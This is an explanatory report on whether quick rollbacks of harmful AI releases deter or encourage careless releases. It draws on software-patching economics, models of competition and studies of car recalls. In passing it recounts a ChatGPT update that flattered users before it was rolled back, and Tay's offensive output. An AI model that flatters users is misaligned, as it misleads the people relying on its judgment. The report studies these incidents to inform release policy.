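# Do rapid rollbacks of harmful AI releases make developers more careful?

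## What is a rollback, and how could it change what a developer does before release?

A rollback replaces a new version of a piece of software with the previous one. Companies that run AI chatbots do this when they find that an update harms or misleads people, or works badly. OpenAI rolled back an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 after the chatbot began to flatter its users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A rollback is one kind of withdrawal, which is any case in which a developer takes all or part of an AI release out of use, temporarily or permanently.

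A quick rollback can clearly limit the damage from a bad release. It is much less obvious that it also makes the developer more careful with the next one, and there are decent reasons to expect it to make the developer less careful.

### How a company swaps one chatbot for another

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs in a data centre rather than on the user's phone or laptop. The app sends the user's words there and receives the model's reply. The developer can change the model, the standing instructions that precede every conversation (the "system prompt"), or the filters on users' messages and the model's replies. Any change applies to every request that arrives afterwards, and users don't have to install anything.

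OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests a candidate model internally, tries it on a small share of users, and then extends it to the rest. The April 2025 update reached everyone over two days. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll it back so that the service would stay stable.

The swap is not always that simple. Anthropic serves Claude through its own platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, on three families of chips. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in this system in August and September 2025. On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a fault that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and it rolled the change back on 2 September. Another fault sent some requests to the wrong servers from 5 August. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September, finished installing it on its own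 platforms and Google's cloud on 16 September, and was still installing it on Amazon's when it published the account. In both cases Anthropic took far longer than a day to notice the fault, so users can be left with a bad version for much longer than the hours a company needs to switch.

Recalling a car works differently. Most carmakers have to ask owners to bring defective cars to a dealer, as Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) point out in *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?*, and then depend on owners turning up. A downloaded program falls in between: its maker can publish a corrected version, but old copies keep running until people replace them. Tesla, however, can correct its Autopilot driving software over the internet. When it did so in 2021 without telling the US road-safety regulator, the regulator replied that the law obliges a carmaker to notify it and start a recall. Elon Musk,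 Tesla's chief executive, has called the word "recall" "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for such updates. Officials at Canada's food inspection agency told Astvansh and colleagues that companies avoid the word because of its bad associations, which suggests that some of the harm a recall does to a company comes from the word itself.

A chatbot rollback is much more like the Tesla update than the trip to the dealer. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download their parameters, and the developer cannot recall those copies, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

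### The kinds of withdrawal

Developers have many options short of withdrawing a model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists more than a dozen responses, from blocking one user to destroying the model. Six cases need separate names, though the second is strictly an alternative to withdrawal and the last happens before release.

- A rollback restores the previous version. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to be less wordy, found that it hurt the quality of its code, and took it out again on 20 April.
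- A patch corrects the defect while the product stays in use. LinkedIn revised an algorithm that predicted names, to reduce its gender bias, in a case recorded by Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*
- A partial restriction keeps the system running for fewer people or purposes. After a defamatory incident the AI video company Synthesia limited content creation to verified business customers and barred topics such as politics and race, Xiao and colleagues report.
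- A temporary suspension takes the system away and later brings it back. Anthropic disabled its Claude Fable 5 model for all customers on 12 June 2026 to comply with a US government order, as it announced in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and restored access on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.
- A permanent withdrawal ends the product. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016, 16 hours after launch, because it was producing offensive messages.
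- A decision not to release keeps the model inside the company. Google's Flamingo is an example of a model that outside users could not reach at all, whatever the company's reasons.

One incident can involve several of these. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt as a stopgap before it began the full rollback. The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between terms more finely than ordinary speech does. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "recall" takes back or disables a system that its professional users already have, while a "withdrawal" stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Most of the cases above would count as recalls if the Act applied to them.

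Withdrawal is an uncommon response to publicly reported AI harms. Xiao and colleagues examined 1,060 incidents from a public repository, using a language model to sort most of them. In a check, the model matched human coders on 87% of the actions. The company or person responsible made some public statement in 51% of cases. Someone removed content or recalled a product in 11%, and changed the system's design in another 11%. Only 4% ended with a product or feature discontinued, and some discontinued features seem to have come back in altered form. The repository draws mainly on news coverage, so it will miss small rollbacks that nobody writes about.

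A shutdown can harm the developer much more than a rollback. A rollback leaves customers with a working, slightly older product. A shutdown can break every application that other firms have built on the model, and may send those firms to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues point out that companies withdrew Tay and Meta's science model Galactica, which lasted three days, before many others depended on them. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that are more deeply integrated into other people's products.

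### Why a way back might make developers more careful, or less

Precaution is the money or time a developer spends before release to make harm less likely or less severe. It might mean testing for another month or starting with a smaller group of users. Even when the testing itself is cheap, a company that delays release risks losing customers to one that does not.

One hypothesis is that withdrawals raise precaution through deterrence, the effect of an expected penalty on behaviour before any harm occurs. Pulling a release is embarrassing and can reduce revenue, annoy customers and lead to lawsuits, so a developer that expects these consequences will test more thoroughly to avoid them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a general version of this argument, in which firms choose how many AI agents to deploy and how much to spend on checking their work, and they check more when unchecked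 work exposes them to more liability or damage to their reputation. Customers can exert a similar pressure without any scandal. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI system suffer losses when it proves unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the provider invests in safety to earn the higher fee. That model leaves out catastrophic risks, where the losses would fall largely on people who buy from neither the provider nor those businesses.

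The rival hypothesis is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone or something else will limit or bear the loss. For example, a driver may park carelessly because the car is insured. A rollback could affect an AI developer in the same way. If the company can withdraw a bad release within a day, a failure causes it only a day's trouble, and it may prefer to release now and see what happens. O'Brien and colleagues raised a version of this worry in 2023. They thought competition might tempt developers to play down risks before launch and place "undue reliance" on correcting the model afterwards. They did not know how large the effect was, and cited companies that had delayed releases for safety tests as well as companies that had rushed.

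Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $10 million and cuts the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 5%. If a failure would cost the developer $400 million, the month saves it $20 million on average and is worth paying for. If the developer can limit that loss to $100 million by withdrawing the release quickly, the same month saves $5 million on average, and a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it. The break-even point is a loss of $200 million. Bad headlines, refunds and lawsuits may push the cost of a withdrawn release back above that point. The two hypotheses disagree largely about whether real companies' losses would be above or below it.

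The $100 million is the developer's private cost, the part of the loss it bears itself. The social cost is the total loss to everyone, including the developer. If users and bystanders lose a further $300 million before the release is withdrawn, the month of testing would have been worthwhile for society, but not for the developer, the only party that could have ordered it. Such gaps are easy to find in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that helps someone make fake intimate images, where the victim bears much of the harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about models that make hacking easier, which mainly harm the people and institutions attacked.

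But if a quick rollback also spares users and bystanders almost all of their losses, skipping the month of testing is sensible, because the developer has found a cheaper way to prevent harm. Less testing is therefore not enough to show that rollbacks have made matters worse. That also depends on how much harm remains and who bears it.

The moral hazard and deterrence hypotheses can also both be true, because they rest on different comparisons. The first is that developers are less careful when they can withdraw a release than when they can't, and the second is that they are more careful when they expect a withdrawal to harm them than when they don't. A company might test less than it would if rollbacks were impossible, but still test more after a humiliating rollback than it did before.

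A withdrawal can also teach the developer something, regardless of how much the developer loses. After the bug that produced stray Thai and Chinese characters, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process, although nothing in its account suggests that the bug was ruinous. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a formal review after every serious incident to find the root cause and why the checks before release missed it. Developers may be able to learn some of this only after release, since testers cannot anticipate every use that millions of people will find for a model.

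Such lessons may not help much with new problems. In September 2025 Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had missed the decline users were reporting, and promised more sensitive ones. When users complained again in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem. The causes were different, so this is weak evidence against learning in general, but it suggests that a developer can learn to catch one bug without getting much better at catching others.

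### Three effects that a fast rollback can be mistaken for

People who praise a quick rollback may mean that it reduced the harm from the current release, that the developer will be more careful next time, or that rivals that saw it happen will be more careful too.

A rollback's effect on harm from the current release is the easiest to check. Researchers could compare the rate of bad replies, or the number of people exposed to them, before and after the switch, and confirm that the older version is safer. This would measure only the effect on future harm. *AI Debris* (2026) covers what a failed system can leave behind in an institution's records and routines.

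Evidence that the same developer had become more careful would have to come from its later releases. Useful signs would be new tests that a model must pass before launch, longer trials, postponed or cancelled releases, and fewer failures of the same type. Promises are weaker evidence, because statements are much more common than corrections in the incident record. Even real changes need a comparison, because developers add tests as their models grow more capable, whether or not there has been a scandal. The ideal comparison would be a similar company that had no withdrawal, but there are few similar companies. Written policies help only if they commit the developer to something. One company's policy mentioned rollbacks and, as a last resort, removal from the market, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised it for not stating precisely what would trigger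 these steps.

Evidence of an effect on rivals would be changes in testing at companies that had not had the failure themselves, made soon after another company's withdrawal and aimed at the same kind of failure. This effect is even harder to establish, because the same journalists and regulators put pressure on every company at once. It is also unclear what lesson a rival would draw. It sees the headlines but usually not the internal review, and it may conclude that a company can survive a bad release. It may also gain the other company's customers. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a cautious firm could bear the cost of pulling a model while less cautious firms benefit from keeping theirs available.

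The speed of a rollback affects only the harm from the current release. A developer that fears the consequences of failure will pull a bad update quickly to limit them, but so will one that planned all along to use withdrawal as a substitute for testing. Outside observers can distinguish the two only by what each does before its next launch.

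## Does being able to patch later lead firms to release sooner and with more defects?

In economic models of the software business, a firm that can cheaply correct its product after selling it releases it earlier, and with more bugs, than a firm that can't. But the models also suggest that this is often good for customers, which complicates the worry that easy rollbacks make AI developers careless. Evidence from real software companies is more limited, and much of it concerns how fast companies fix known flaws rather than how many flaws their releases contain.

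### Why a bigger market favours an earlier release

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) sets out the basic model. In it, a software firm whose product still contains bugs can delay the release to remove more of them, or start selling now and send out patches later. The firm chooses when to release and how much to spend on patching.

A patch is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy. Suppose a firm spends $1 million fixing a bug. That comes to $100 per customer if it has 10,000 customers, but only ten cents if it has 10 million. The $1 million is a fixed cost, meaning it stays the same however many copies the firm has sold. By contrast, a carmaker that pays a mechanic $100 to repair each car would spend $1 billion on 10 million cars.

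Some simplified algebra shows why this affects the release date. Let N be the number of customers and v(t, p) the firm's earnings from each one, before repair costs, if it releases at time t and puts effort p into repairs. A software firm pays a fixed amount F(p) for its patches, so its profit is

N × v(t, p) − F(p).

A firm that has to repair each item separately, at a cost of c(p) per item, has a profit of

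N × v(t, p) − N × c(p), or N × [v(t, p) − c(p)].

In the second case, doubling the number of customers, N, doubles the profit but does not change which t and p are best. In the first case, the benefit of patching grows with N but the cost doesn't, so a software firm with more customers will spend more on patches. Likewise, Arora and colleagues find that market size affects quality in their model of software but not in their model of physical goods.

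The extra patching then brings the release date forward. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) show that patching and early release are "strategic complements", meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile. A firm with a good patching team loses less from each bug it ships, so it gains less by delaying release to look for bugs. A large market therefore encourages ship-and-patch, which means releasing a product with known or suspected defects and correcting them after users run into them.

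At comparable costs, the firm in this model releases a buggier product than a maker of physical goods would, but it also spends more on support after the sale. It shifts some of its effort from before the launch to after it.

### Why customers may prefer a buggy product now

According to *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. This is surprising, since most complaints about the software industry are that it releases products too early and with too many bugs.

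A firm may test a program for longer than is best for the firm and its customers combined, because a buggy program can still be very useful and the firm usually can't charge customers for the whole benefit. Suppose that having a program a month sooner is worth $50 million to customers, and that the firm can collect $30 million of this. Another month of testing would prevent $35 million of losses from bugs, all of which the firm would bear through refunds and lower prices. The firm will test for another month, because it gives up $30 million to save $35 million. But the customers and the firm together give up $50 million to save the same $35 million, so releasing the buggy version a month earlier would have left them better off overall.

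This argument is strongest when the people who suffer from the bugs also benefit from early access and can refuse to pay full price for a bad product. It is much weaker when the bugs hurt someone else.

Early users also find bugs. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) models the number of new bugs discovered each day as a detection rate multiplied by the number of bugs not yet found. Before release, the detection rate depends on the firm's testers. After release, it is the number of users multiplied by the share who send in reports and by the rate at which each user encounters a given bug. If 1,000 bugs remain and the testers find 1% of them a day, the firm learns of ten on the first day. With a million users, a tenth of whom send reports, and a one-in-a-million daily chance that each user encounters a given bug, the detection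 rate is 10% and the firm learns of about 100.

The reports can be very valuable. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day by 2010, and Microsoft said error reports helped it remove more than half of the errors in Office XP with one set of updates. August and Niculescu add that a company's testers often can't reproduce an error a customer has found, because it is caused by the customer's particular combination of machine and software. No amount of extra lab testing would reliably find such errors.

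Their model also includes reasons to wait. Users who suffer crashes or security attacks think less of the firm, and this loss of goodwill grows with the number of bugs and the number of users. Buggy products also spread more slowly. August and Niculescu show that in some cases a firm should release later when its customers become better at reporting errors.

Chatbot developers can also learn about defects from their users, but only the defects that users notice. Users notice a crash, but someone whose bad idea a chatbot has praised may be pleased and not report it. For defects like sycophancy, having more users therefore helps less than the model implies.

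### What a competitor changes

The 2003 version of the model also covers a market with two firms. The firm whose product offers customers more value always releases earlier than a sole seller would. Its product has more bugs at first, but its customers get it sooner and receive better support afterwards. A sole seller releases later than is best for society, so at least part of the shift to an earlier release is an improvement.

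Kim, Koenigsberg and Ofek (2022) reach a more pessimistic result in *I Don't "Recall"*. In their model, two firms each have a new product and can either launch it at once or first run tests that take time but guarantee it has no defects. A firm that skips the tests may win the early customers, but it risks a recall, which costs money and damages the product's reputation when the firm tries to sell it again. Competition can push both firms to skip the tests, even though both would have earned more if both had tested.

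Suppose two firms would each earn $50 million if both tested and $30 million if both rushed. If only one rushed, it would earn $70 million and the other would earn $20 million. Each firm earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and earn $30 million. A firm that switched to testing on its own would earn only $20 million. To earn $50 million each, they would need an agreement or a rule that applied to both.

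Kim and colleagues find that firms sometimes become more inclined to rush a release as the consequences of a recall grow more severe. The effect depends on the possibility that a rival goes bankrupt, presumably because the survivor would then have the market to itself. It probably matters more for AI start-ups than for Google or Microsoft, which are unlikely to go bankrupt because of one harmful release.

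The general problem of both firms rushing seems more relevant to AI, since developers compete for many of the same customers and release new models often. But AI developers have no test that guarantees a release is free of defects, so waiting achieves less for them than for the firms in this model. That makes rushing more tempting and also somewhat less regrettable.

The two models differ in how much it costs to fix a failure. Arora and colleagues assume that patches are cheap to distribute, and in their two-firm market the better firm's customers are better off. Kim and colleagues assume a costly recall, and the firms can end up worse off. A chatbot rollback is technically much more like distributing a patch, but the embarrassment may be closer to that of a recall.

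### Software that the vendor runs itself

When customers have to install patches themselves, delays can cause serious harm. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry ransomware exploited the same flaw, attacking thousands of computers and paralysing hospitals in England (Jo 2017, *The effect of competition intensity on software security*). A company that hosts its own software avoids this delay.

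In *Patching the Cloud*, Choudhary and Zhang (2015) compared vendors that host their own software with vendors whose customers run it themselves. They pointed out that a hosting vendor bears more of the cost of defects because it is responsible for keeping the software running. One might therefore expect it to take more care before release.

Their model gives the opposite result. The hosting vendor does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller proportion of them. It pays more for defects than the traditional vendor but still makes a larger profit. One plausible explanation is that customers will pay more for software when they don't have to run it or cope with its failures themselves. Each week of testing then costs the vendor more in lost sales.

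This case is closer to that of a chatbot than the one in *Sell First, Fix Later* is, since chatbot developers also host their own models. It also gives a reason to doubt that having to deal with their own failures is enough to make AI developers careful. A developer can bear more of the losses from failure and still release sooner, if the same arrangement makes early release more profitable. The result doesn't refute the deterrence hypothesis, though, because Choudhary and Zhang compare two ways of selling software rather than larger and smaller losses for the same developer.

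The result also doesn't show that hosted software is bad for society, because fixing defects takes time and money, and some are too minor to be worth fixing. Choudhary and Zhang find that a hosting vendor may leave fewer defects in its product than would be socially efficient, and that the traditional vendor then leaves even fewer. In those cases, the hosting vendor's lower standard is closer to the efficient one.

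### When a rollback makes less testing the right choice

These models deal mainly with costs that fall on the vendor or its customers. An AI release can also harm people who never chose to use it, and Lam (2015) notes in a paper on cybersecurity that vendors try to minimise only their own costs.

In an invented example, ten more days of testing would cost a developer $20 million and cut the chance of a serious failure from 20% to 10%. A failure would cost society $400 million, including $35 million that the developer would bear through refunds, lost subscribers and perhaps a lower share price.

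Testing reduces the chance of failure by ten percentage points, so on average it saves society 10% of $400 million, or $40 million, which is twice the cost of testing. But it saves the developer only 10% of $35 million, or $3.5 million, so a developer that considers only its own finances will release the model now. Making the developer pay for the other $365 million of harm, for instance through legal liability, would reverse the decision.

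Now suppose the developer can roll the release back quickly, cutting the total loss from a failure to $100 million. Ten more days of testing would still cost $20 million but would save society only $10 million on average. Releasing early would now be the right choice for society as well as for the developer. The table adds the cost of testing to the average loss from failure in each case.

| Whose costs | Release now | Test for ten more days |
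|---|---|---|
| Developer, no rollback | $7 million | $23.5 million |
| Society, no rollback | $80 million | $60 million |
| Society, with rollback | $20 million | $30 million |

The developer releases at once whether or not it can roll back, but being able to roll back cuts the average cost to society from $80 million to $20 million. Forcing the developer to test, with no way to roll back, would cut it only to $60 million.

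The example favours rollbacks because the developer would not have tested anyway, so being able to roll back could not make it less careful. If the same $400 million loss instead consisted of $220 million for the developer and $180 million for other people, testing would cost the developer $20 million and save it $22 million, so it would test. Now suppose the developer gains the ability to roll back, which cuts its own loss from a failure to $140 million but leaves other people's loss unchanged, perhaps because the harm is done within minutes. Testing would then save the developer only $14 million, so it would stop testing. The average harm to other people would double from $18 million to $36 million, and the total cost to society would rise from $60 million to $64 million.

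This is the harmful form of moral hazard, and it requires two conditions. Before the rollback was available, the developer's own losses must have been large enough to make it test, and the rollback must protect the developer much better than it protects the public. In this example, the rollback does net harm only if the total loss from a failure stays above $300 million. If the rollback reduces the loss below that, society is better off even though the developer has stopped testing.

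The $20 million also excludes what users lose by waiting. If having the model ten days sooner would be worth $30 million to them, beyond what the developer could charge, the full cost of testing is $50 million. Testing saves at most $40 million, so the developer should release at once even if it can't roll the model back. This is the earlier point about monopolists that release late. The case for delay is therefore weakest for very useful products whose failures are mild.

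### Where chatbots differ from ordinary software

In *Sell First, Fix Later*, a larger market favours early release because the firm spreads the cost of a patch over more customers. But if each user of a chatbot might use it to harm somebody else, the harm also grows with the number of users, and the developer doesn't bear it. Developers of the most popular chatbots would then have the strongest private reasons to release early, and the gap between private and social cost would also be largest for their chatbots.

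Defects are also harder to locate in a chatbot than in ordinary software. A programmer can often trace a crash to a particular piece of code and rewrite it, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and there is usually no single faulty line to correct. Sometimes the developer struggles even to confirm a fault, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026, when its evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problems users reported.

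A rollback avoids this problem, because a developer can remove a faulty version without understanding the fault. In that respect, a rollback takes less work than a patch. But it also removes the new version's improvements. A firm in *Sell First, Fix Later* keeps its early start because its customers go on using the patched product. A developer that rolls a model back after four days gains four days, and must still fix the fault before releasing the improvements again. This makes rushing less attractive than it is in the patching models. However, subscribers usually keep paying while the older version is running, so the developer may lose very little revenue.

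A repair can also cause new problems or fail to solve the old one. Hurley (2022) lists faulty fixes from several large companies, including a VMware patch that attackers could bypass and five repairs to Dell software that still left Windows open to attack. Jerry Murphy, an analyst at the research firm Nemertes, blamed the pressure to act fast and described the attitude as "People are hurting now. We need to put that fix out now". August, Dao and Kim point out that automatic updates are also risky, because patches aren't always stable, and some of Microsoft's have crashed the computers they were supposed to protect. In January 2018 Microsoft withdrew patches for the Meltdown and Spectre flaws after users complained that their computers would no longer start.

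Small changes to a chatbot can have side effects. When Anthropic told Claude to be less wordy in April 2026, the instruction also made its code worse. A rollback is safer than a new patch because millions of people have already used the older version and most of its faults are known. But a developer that can't or won't roll back, for example because the older version has its own serious flaw, has to try a new fix on live users. If such fixes often fail, releasing early costs more than the patching models suggest.

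### What researchers have measured in real companies

Outside pressure can make software vendors repair their products faster. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a paper on companies that pay outsiders to find flaws, summarises an empirical study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), which found that vendors release patches sooner when a security flaw is made public. This fits the idea that delay hurts a vendor more once the flaw is widely known. The pressure is a kind of deterrence, but it begins only after the defective product is on the market.

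Rushed patches can be faulty. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* also describes a 2008 model in which a planner acting for society decides when to disclose flaws, and must push vendors to patch quickly without causing too many bad patches.

The evidence on competition is mixed. One security flaw often affects the products of several vendors. Using data on many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared the time vendors took to release a patch with the number of other vendors that shared the flaw. It found that competition led vendors to patch faster. Sharing a flaw with direct rivals had an effect, and so did sharing it with companies in entirely different markets.

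The closest equivalent in AI is probably a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail) that works on several companies' chatbots. If the result carries over, a developer would fix such a jailbreak sooner than a fault found only in its own model.

By contrast, Jo's study of 586 security flaws that web browser makers patched between 2007 and 2016 finds that they released patches faster when the market was more concentrated. This effect was smaller when one company was very dominant. For a given number of competitors, more dominant companies patched more slowly.

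Jo explains this with a model in which browsers are free and companies compete for users through security alone. Each company earns an amount *a* per user. Improving security becomes steadily more expensive, at a rate set by a cost parameter *φ*, and a share *B* of users never switch browsers. With *n* companies, each one chooses a security level of

s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ].

A browser company with no competitors chooses a security level of zero, since its users have nowhere else to go. The level is highest with two companies and falls as more enter, because each can gain only a small share of the market by improving. With ten companies, it is 60% of what it is with two. The ten together spend more on security than two would, but every user gets a less secure browser. Loyal users weaken the incentive further. If half of users will never switch, each company's security level is about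 30% lower than if all of them were willing to switch.

Many people use chatbots without paying, so the browser market may be a better guide to AI than markets for paid software. Neither study settles whether more competition would make AI developers respond faster, partly because the two studies define competition differently. Arora, Forman and colleagues counted the vendors that shared a flaw, while Jo measured how concentrated a single market was.

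A bigger problem is that all of these studies measure how quickly companies repair flaws, which Jo treats as a sign of how much a company invests in security. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, however, heavy spending on patches accompanies early, buggy releases, so a fast patch or rollback is poor evidence that a company was careful before launch.

A direct test would compare the number of defects at launch before and after patching became easy. Video games suit this test because publishers could not correct cartridge games after selling them, but can easily update games on consoles with an internet connection. Cars that receive software updates remotely could similarly be compared with cars that have to be taken to a dealer for updates.

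Such a comparison would have to allow for the growth of software. August and Niculescu note that Windows grew from 16 million lines of code in NT 4.0 to 50 million in Vista, so a later version could contain far more bugs even if Microsoft had become more careful. The comparison would also have to allow for differences in how companies develop software. In figures that August and Niculescu reproduce, organisations with the least disciplined development processes had 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code, and those with the most disciplined had 1.05. A difference that large could easily hide the effect of being able to patch.

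For a chatbot, where lines of code would be the wrong measure, the nearest equivalent would be the rate of bad replies in the first days after each launch, before the developer had corrected anything. Outsiders can test a sample of prompts, but only the developer has the full record of conversations needed to calculate that rate.

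## Do car recalls make later cars safer?

Carmakers have recalled defective vehicles for decades, so researchers can check whether the carmakers' later cars were better. The most direct evidence suggests that cars became slightly more reliable after large recalls, though some of the improvement may have causes other than greater care. Most of this evidence comes from recalls in which a mechanic had to repair each car. Remote software recalls are more like a chatbot rollback, but there is much less evidence on them, and Tesla's and Waymo's experience with them is not very encouraging.

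### How a US recall works

Either a carmaker or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, can start a recall. A carmaker may do so on its own initiative or because NHTSA is investigating it, but not every investigation ends in a recall. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an inquiry it had opened in 2022 into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

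Carmakers pay for recall repairs. A 2009 article from the Cato Institute estimated that they spent well over $12 billion a year fixing vehicles in the US, although this included ordinary warranty work.

The owner usually has to bring a recalled car in for repair, and many don't. *A cross-disciplinary review of product recall research*, by Li, Bapuji and colleagues, counts 786 US vehicle recalls in 2020, covering 31.63 million cars, or about 40,000 per recall. The American Marketing Association's *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (2021) reports that an online NHTSA campaign urging owners to respond led to about 20,700 extra repairs per non-airbag recall. An increase of that size suggests that a large share of owners had been ignoring recall notices.

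### What happened after large recalls

*The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, 2013) covers 27 car makes, owned by 14 companies, from 1995 to 2011. These makes accounted for about 95% of US passenger-car sales. Of the 459 observations, one per make per year, 384 included recalls.

They measured the size of a make's recalls as the number of cars it recalled in a year divided by its sales in the previous year. The average was 0.88. They then looked at three later outcomes:

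- reliability, based on the number of problems per 100 new cars that owners reported after 90 days in an annual survey by the research firm J.D. Power
- injuries caused by faults in the vehicle, per million cars the make had sold in the previous year
- the number of recalls the make had in a year.

The study allows carmakers time to respond by comparing recalls in one year with reliability in the next year, and with injuries and recalls in the year after that. For example, it compares a recall in January 2004 with reliability in 2005 and with injuries and recalls in 2006. The researchers counted recalls in the second half of a year toward the following year, so carmakers had between six and 18 months to improve their cars before the reliability survey.

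They also tested whether a make whose recalls had grown since the previous year went on to improve more than a make whose recalls had not. Comparing changes rather than levels keeps permanent differences between makes, such as one always building better cars, from distorting the result. The researchers also allowed for changes that affected the whole industry in a given year.

Larger recalls preceded better reliability, fewer injuries and fewer later recalls. The table shows the estimated effect of increasing recall size by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a quantity varies), which here is about four times the make's annual sales. The low-rated and high-rated brands are those a quarter and three quarters of the way up the public's quality ratings.

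| Later change in | Low-rated brand | Average brand | High-rated brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems per 100 new cars | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.32 |
| Injuries per million cars sold | −4.11 | −3.86 | −3.53 |
| Recalls per year | −0.28 | −0.27 | −0.25 |

These are small effects for such large recalls. The average make had about 70 injuries per million cars sold and 7.3 recalls a year, so the effects amount to 5.5% fewer injuries and 3.7% fewer recalls. By the same estimates, a make that recalled extra cars equal to only one year's sales would have about 1.4% fewer injuries and 0.9% fewer recalls.

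Kalaignanam and colleagues also give larger figures, of 2.8 fewer problems and 6.7 fewer injuries, but these are misleading for a typical brand. In their model, for a make that shares parts between its models to an average extent, each unit of recall size improves reliability by

0.684 − 0.106 × (the brand's quality rating out of ten).

At the average rating of 5.11, this comes to 0.142. Multiplying it by 4.09, the standard deviation of recall size, gives the 0.58 in the table. The 2.8 is 0.684 × 4.09, the effect for a brand with a rating of zero.

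### Why some carmakers improved more than others

Car makes whose models had more in common improved more in reliability after a recall. The researchers treated a make as sharing more if it had fewer factories, fewer basic vehicle designs, a narrower range of engines and fewer models. Larger recalls clearly preceded better reliability at makes with high sharing, but the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero at makes with low sharing.

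The likely reason is that a lesson from one car model can be applied to the others. If five models use the same brake, a carmaker that finds a flaw in it can fix it in all five. After Toyota's 2009 recall, some commentators blamed shared parts for spreading defects, but the study found no sign that sharing parts made cars less reliable overall.

A developer's successive chatbots often share training methods and safety tests, so a lesson from one failure could likewise improve several later models. But the lesson would have to be about those methods or tests, and a developer can roll back a chatbot without learning such a lesson.

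Respected brands improved less. Kalaignanam and colleagues suggest that the public is more forgiving of a respected brand and treats its recall as a freak event, so the company has less reason to change. The deterrence hypothesis predicts this pattern, since the brands that expected more punishment improved more. But respected brands may also have had fewer defects left to remove. A good reputation could also have the opposite effect, because a company that charges more for its quality has more to lose. Rhee argues that a reputation for quality can either increase or reduce a carmaker's attention to its errors.

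### Did the carmakers really become more careful?

A car make that has an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even if it changes nothing. This effect, called regression to the mean, is a serious problem for any study of what happens after failures. It appears in the data of Kalaignanam and colleagues, where, other things being equal, a rise of ten injuries per million cars for a make was followed by a fall of about four the next year.

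The study estimates the effect of recalls beyond this rebound. That solves only part of the problem, because a large recall may itself be a sign of an unusually bad year in ways that the earlier injury and reliability figures don't reflect.

Car recalls may also rise and fall in cycles. *Subverting Process-Based Controls* argues that this is partly because opportunistic behaviour spreads among connected companies in a supply network, and it reproduces similar cycles in a computer simulation. If so, recalls could fall after a peak as part of the cycle, even if companies learned nothing from them.

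The number of recalls also depends on how hard people look for defects and whether companies admit to them. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) finds that news coverage affects how often firms voluntarily recall products with serious defects, but not how often they are forced to recall products. Closer scrutiny after a large recall should uncover more defects, so it can't easily explain why later recalls fell. But *Product Recall*, a review of marketing research by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, raises the possibility that managers might also react to bad publicity by holding back recalls they would otherwise have made. That would make a carmaker look safer than it was.

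The reliability result is the most convincing part of the 2013 study because it comes from owners of new cars, and neither the carmaker nor the regulator decides what owners report. It also covers models that the carmaker never recalled.

The fall in injuries is harder to interpret, because recalls also make existing cars safer. Bae and Benítez-Silva (2011), in *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?*, compared accidents among drivers of particular models with the rate at which carmakers recalled those models. A 10% increase in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by 0.78% to 1.6%. The reduction was larger for recalls classed as hazardous, and when more owners of a model got the repair, it had fewer accidents in the following years. An earlier version of the paper, Benitez-Silva and Bae (2005), put the reduction at about 2%.

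This is good evidence that recalls prevent accidents in defective cars already on the road, much as a rollback limits the harm from the current release. The study was not designed to show whether carmakers took more care over later designs, so it can't separate learning from deterrence. Regression to the mean could also affect its estimate if carmakers recall models after an unusual run of accidents. The link between repairs and accidents makes that less likely to explain the whole effect, though owners who respond to recalls may also be safer drivers.

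Repairs to older cars may also explain much of the fall in injuries that Kalaignanam and colleagues found. They estimate that better reliability accounts for only about a fifth of the fall at the average brand.

These results don't show why reliability improved. A carmaker may have found the cause of a defect and removed it from later models, or the recall may have been so expensive that the carmaker spent more on testing. The study would give the same result either way. If the possibility of a recall makes all carmakers more careful all the time, comparing their behaviour before and after their own recalls would also miss this deterrent effect. The total effect of the recall system on safety could then be much larger than the figures in the table.

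### Do companies learn more from recalls they choose?

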